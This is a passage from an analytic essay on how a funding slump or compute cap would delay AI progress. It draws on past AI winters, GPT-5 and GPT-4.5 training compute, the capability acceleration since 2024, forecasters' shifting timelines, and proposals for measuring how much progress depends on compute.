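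In *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, Gloor (2023) says the overhang argument works only if transformative AI comes after the "ramp-up" phase, in which developers keep spending more on each training run until they reach the most they are willing to spend. During the ramp-up, developers can already scale up quickly by spending more, so faster progress now mainly brings transformative AI forward and does little to prevent a later jump.

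### What carries over to a shortage of money

A developer under a legal cap can keep buying chips and use them to serve customers. When the cap ends, the developer can use them for a larger training run. In the hypothetical industry from earlier sections, installed compute grows almost 16-fold during a three-year cap if spending continues as before, but only about fivefold during a three-year spending plateau.

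Developers short of money would probably use whatever chips they could afford, leaving few spare for a larger run. The main exceptions are chips left idle by a bankruptcy and chips that a company had moved from research to serving customers. AI Impacts says overhang clearly doesn't apply to policies that slow AI by making compute more expensive. A funding shortage is more like those policies than like a cap, because it also limits how much compute developers can buy.

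Chip designs and training methods still improve during a slump. But companies can use these advances only once they have the money to buy new chips and the time to install them, so progress would rebound more gradually than after a cap.

A slump is easier to reverse than a ban in one respect, because investors need no new law to start spending again. Heninger points out that governments rarely repeal a ban completely, and that the coalition that won a temporary ban will probably try to extend it.

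### What might not come back

An advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build, so one that a manufacturer cancels in 2027 and orders again in 2029 opens in 2033 or 2034 instead of 2031 or 2032. The loss would therefore come years after investment recovered. At first, chip makers could meet new orders with capacity left idle during the slump, so the cancellation would hurt most if demand then returned to its pre-slump path. Power plants take less time to build, so canceling one could hold back data centers sooner.

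Heninger expects venture capital to return quickly but talent to return more slowly, because students choose other subjects and researchers change careers. A reader of *Against argument from overhang risk* thinks talent would be lost this way only if a pause lasted at least five years and people expected it to last even longer. A short slump might therefore do little damage to the supply of new researchers. It could still break up a company's teams, and a rival that hired the same people might not continue their projects.

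Investors who have lost money may want to see profits before they fund growth again. US telecom spending, for instance, recovered only slowly after the bust of 2000. New AI companies would suffer most from this caution.

### How long did earlier AI winters last?

AI has lost funding before, in periods known as AI winters. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter* article dates the two main ones to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Thomas Haigh, who writes on the history of computing, disputes the first one in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM). His lecture slides show that membership in the AI group of the main US computing society rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

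Some programs did lose their funding in the 1970s. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes a speech-recognition program that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 1971 at $3 million per year. After five years, DARPA ended it without the planned follow-on, and large-scale funding returned only in 1984.

The research survived partly because companies continued it. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the program at Carnegie Mellon University, moved to IBM and then to a subsidiary of Exxon. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, and DARPA began funding it in 1986. Many of the original institutions also joined the new program, so eight years without large-scale funding had not destroyed the field's expertise.

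The winter that began in the late 1980s was much longer. Federal funding for AI research, including DARPA's Strategic Computing Program, had risen from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Much of the private money went into expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a two-decade slump after the boom.

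| Measure | Decline | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's large-scale funding for speech recognition | Ended about 1976 | 1984 |
| DARPA's information sciences budget, which included basic AI research | From $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996 | Not by 1996 |
| Attendance at AI conferences | Peaked in 1986, lowest around 1999 | Early 2010s |
| References to AI in books | Peaked in the 1980s | Still falling in 2010 |

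Attendance thus took about 25 years to return to its peak. Attendance is only a rough measure of staffing, because universities changed more slowly than companies. In *Between the Booms*, Haigh reports no evidence that established AI faculty left for other fields in large numbers, but grants became harder to win, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdocs. Most researchers at today's leading developers work for companies, without the protection of a university post, so a similar loss of funding could scatter them faster. AI funding and publications rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the decline was not worldwide.

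Recovery from a purely financial slump would probably take far less than twenty-five years. Companies that bought expert systems to automate expertise were disappointed because they had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 the computer maker DEC, whose system was the best-known success, had 59 technical staff doing this work. AI recovered with a different technology, neural networks, which had been marginal until the 2010s. The length of the winter therefore reflects how long it took to develop something better, as well as how long it took for money to return.

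*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) applies the history of expert systems to the boom in language models. The comparison fits best if customers decide the models aren't worth their price. If customers keep paying and only lenders withdraw, companies would have a working product to rebuild from, and recovery should take years rather than decades.

Computers also became far cheaper during the long winter because businesses, households and video-game players kept buying them, so researchers who returned to neural networks found powerful hardware already on sale. A future winter might lack this advantage because Nvidia now sells mostly to data centers, and an AI slump of that length would leave far fewer customers to pay for better AI chips.

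## How well have these models been tested?

Models of reduced AI investment have not been tested against a real cutback, because none has yet happened with today's methods. The AI winters came before these methods, and compute for frontier language models has grown rapidly since 2020.

Past trends are of limited use for testing these models because compute, research staff, spending and capability all rose together. Suppose effective compute grew by 1.18 orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, with 0.70 from training compute and 0.48 from better algorithms. The algorithmic gains could come from the passage of time, as in Cotra's model, or from growth in experiment compute, as in the main model of Whitfill and colleagues. The table below shows growth in effective compute, in OOMs per year, under each explanation.

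| Growth of compute | Algorithms improve with time | Algorithms improve with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5× per year | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 4× per year | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| 2.2× per year (growth rate halves) | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| None | 0.48 | 0 |

The two explanations fit steady growth equally well, and their predictions differ by only about 6% if compute growth dips from 5× to 4× per year. Measurements of progress are far too noisy to detect this difference. Economists call it an identification problem when several explanations fit the same data. Only a large change in one of the proposed causes would show which explanation is right.

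Capability also affects compute, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more of it. A correlation between the two therefore overstates how much compute contributes to capability.

On a logarithmic plot, OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons form nearly parallel lines. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that compute growth causes proportional growth in time horizons, but the causal claim rests on their equations, not on the plot. Their test on Llama and Qwen models doesn't help establish causation, because it compares models built with the same algorithms.

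### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 broke this pattern and used less than its immediate predecessor. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

The explanation is post-training, which follows pre-training and includes reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, new post-training methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. For illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget.

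OpenAI's total R&D compute still grew, with projected spending on it rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so this case does not test a spending cut. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but that this would have taken more experiments than it had the time or compute to run. If so, experiments limited progress more than the final training run did, which supports models that emphasize experiment compute. But this is an outsider's reconstruction, and the comparison of training compute is uncertain. For example, if OpenAI used a larger model to write training text for GPT-5, one could argue that part of the larger model's compute belongs in GPT-5's total.

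The episode also shows that one discovery could easily mislead anyone measuring the effect of a slump in investment. If training compute normally grows 5× per year, a tenfold gain in efficiency offsets about 17 months without that growth. Had investment collapsed just before the new methods appeared, capabilities might have kept rising, and observers might have concluded that compute hardly mattered.

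GPT-4.5 is a better test of what additional training compute does. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compares eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, presumably with similar methods. It uses the resulting relationship between compute and benchmark scores to predict how much GPT-4.5 should have gained from ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 gained at least that much, but OpenAI had also had about two years to improve its methods, so compute alone should not account for the whole gain.

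A large training run can deliver the predicted gains and still produce a worse model than a better method would. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Public data cannot confirm this yet, because the largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's.

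### Does compute explain the faster index?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90% faster in April 2024. It also cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. If progress is proportional to compute growth, a 90% acceleration requires compute growth to rise from 5× to about 21× per year.

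Nothing like that happened to total compute. OpenAI's fleet, for instance, only quadrupled each year. Training compute for the best models grew unusually slowly. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times its training compute.

One estimate cited by Epoch AI is that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, after which that pace would be very hard to sustain. Yet the index has kept rising at about 14 points per year since September 2024. Either developers increased post-training compute more slowly than the estimate, or further improvements in methods took over.

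Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting eight kinds of curve to part of the data and checking how well each predicted later results. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models progressing two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not determine a growth rate.

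The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike in the work that developers have recently trained them to do. But the measure also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

Epoch AI cannot separate the causes of the 2024 acceleration because, within a few months, developers began to use more inference compute, do more reinforcement learning and train models to reason in writing before answering. Part of the acceleration may not be real. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that modeling assumptions set the spacing of the ECI's scale. A shared measurement error could therefore explain why the index and METR's time horizons both sped up that year.

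The same difficulty arises with a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI, but Anthropic kept the details secret. The post lists more training compute as another likely factor. If both contributed, outsiders can't tell how much each added.

METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration rests on much better data, but the estimated size of the acceleration depends on which models are included. thezvi notes that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. Adding newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7× to 1.9×.

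The evidence since 2024 therefore counts against a strict rule that progress follows compute growth. But it does not show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing, because developers had more compute every year and could use it to test and scale up the new methods.

### Developers with less compute

Companies with fewer chips than the leaders seem to offer a natural comparison. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that frontier capabilities reach open models small enough for a personal computer in less than a year. This might suggest that a large shortage of compute delays a developer by only a few months.

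A follower can copy the leader's methods, so a lag of about a year doesn't show whether algorithmic progress depends on compute. Suppose the follower always has a sixteenth of the leader's compute, a gap of 1.2 orders of magnitude. If algorithmic progress depended on compute and the follower had to discover every method itself, it would be about 21 months behind. If it learned each method from the leader immediately, only its smaller training runs would hold it back, and it would be about 12 months behind. The lag would also be about 12 months if algorithmic progress did not depend on compute at all.

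Distillation can shorten the lag further. But a follower may have weaker researchers or worse data, which would make the lag longer than a shortage of compute alone would. Some small open models come from companies with plenty of compute, such as Google, so their lag is weak evidence of what a shortage does.

In an industry-wide slump, the leaders would slow down too, so everyone would have fewer new methods to copy. Followers' lag therefore probably understates the delay from an industry-wide cut of the same size, unless they are behind for reasons other than compute.

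A developer that lost compute while its rivals kept theirs would provide better evidence. Three cases come close, but each has complications:

- **DeepSeek** developed several efficient training methods under US export controls. But it could also learn from American models, and nobody knows what it would have achieved with unrestricted access to chips.
- **SpaceXAI** gave up about 300,000 H100-equivalents when Anthropic rented Colossus 1 in 2026. That was half of the compute it had been using in December 2025, but its larger Colossus 2 site probably more than made up for the loss. Anthropic gained about a quarter of its December fleet, but its acceleration had begun in October 2025, before the deal.
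- **Anthropic** postponed its next flagship model but continued smaller experiments. Comparing the planned and actual results would show how much the experiments made up for, but outsiders do not know the original plan.

### The forecasters' record

Forecasters' past predictions of when AI will reach certain capabilities test the baseline timeline, not the estimated delay from reduced investment. Those predicted dates have changed a great deal. The table below draws mostly on the history in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its December 2025 update.

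| Forecast | Earlier date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, human-level AI | 2010 (forecast in 1988) | 2040 (forecast in 1999) |
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, human-level AI | 2040 (2023) | Late 2020s or early 2030s, with newer data |
| AI Futures Project's models, full automation of coding | 2027–2028 (April 2025) | 2032 (December 2025) |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | Early 2032 (December 2025) | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
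| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 (December 2025) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |

The roboticist Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI by comparing computers' speed with the brain's. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000 and predicted it for the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers the record of such forecasts surprisingly good. That judgment is partly circular. Human-level AI has not arrived, so a forecast of the late 2020s looks good mainly to people who already expect it soon.

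The AI Futures Project attributes its shift of three to five years mostly to better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, rather than to new evidence. In particular, it lowered its estimate of the speedup before full automation. The shift is larger than most of the delays calculated above for a three-year slump, which range from about one to three years.

Less than a year later, METR's report on Anthropic suggested a larger speedup from AI, and the group moved its dates much earlier. Uncertainty about this speedup has therefore pushed the forecast both later and earlier. thezvi adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15–1.3× this year.

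Predicting dates accurately would not validate a model's estimates of delay. A model in which algorithms improve on a fixed schedule could predict the arrival of the Automated Coder to the month and still badly underestimate how much a loss of compute would delay it.

### Why a delay can be more reliable than a date

A modeler estimates a delay by running the same model twice, with and without the spending cut, and subtracting one predicted date from the other. Errors that shift both dates by the same amount cancel out.

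For example, a modeler may overestimate the effective compute required for a milestone by three OOMs. If effective compute grows 1.18 OOMs per year, the baseline date will be two and a half years too late. The date with a three-year stop in compute growth will be too late by the same amount, so the calculated delay will still be 1.8 years, as long as the milestone falls after the stop.

If both dates are equally uncertain, the uncertainty of the delay is

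u × √(2 × (1 − c))

where u is the standard deviation of each date and c is the correlation between them. Suppose each date has a standard deviation of three years. With a correlation of 0.95, the delay has a standard deviation of just under one year. With a correlation of 0.5, it has the full three years. Modelers therefore have to use the same randomly drawn inputs in both runs. Comparing dates from two different models, or from one model before and after an update, loses most of this advantage.

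Errors about compute itself do not cancel out. The same three-year stop causes a delay of 1.2 years if algorithms improve 10× per year rather than 3×, and eventually a delay of three years if algorithmic progress depends on compute alone.

As with Cotra's anchors, an error in the baseline date also changes the delay if the slowdown is permanent.

### Which measurements would help?

The most direct test would be for AI companies to vary their research teams' compute at random, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. The table below uses the weights on compute from earlier sections to show how much research effort should remain if compute is cut and staff stays the same.

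| Source of the weight on compute | Weight | Compute halved | Compute cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, with labor | 0.33 | 80% | 47% |
| AI Futures Project | 0.40 | 76% | 40% |
| Tadepalli | 0.45 | 73% | 35% |
| Share of spending | 0.67 | 63% | 21% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, compute alone | 1 | 50% | 10% |

Halving compute would barely distinguish the first three rows, because research output is hard to measure to within a few percent. Cutting compute tenfold would separate them better and also show whether labor can replace compute in a severe shortage. A company might accept a cut that large for a few small teams.

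The results would still need careful interpretation, because a team with few chips could benefit from discoveries that other teams share. A trial of a few months would also end before researchers had fully adapted to having fewer chips, and it would not show how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Companies could learn more from records they already keep. METR saw Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, according to passages that thezvi quotes. Comparing similar records from several companies would show whether algorithms improved faster where experiment compute grew faster. Outsiders don't even know the training compute of many recent closed models, as a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* suggests.

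Retraining old designs at larger scale would show how much measured algorithmic progress depends on the size of training runs. The MIT team had to extrapolate from about 10¹⁷ FLOP to a typical 2023 run of 1.3×10²² FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s could complete the larger run in about nine hours. LSTMs would take longer because they use modern chips less efficiently, and a proper comparison needs several runs, but a large AI company could easily afford the experiment.

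Forecasters could also publish their predictions before a slump begins. If compute stopped growing, the models' predictions would differ widely within a year. Algorithmic progress would continue at its full rate if it followed a fixed schedule, at 76% of that rate with the AI Futures Project's weights, and at about 38% if it depended on compute alone. Existing estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than a factor of ten, so researchers would have to measure it the same way before and after compute stopped growing.
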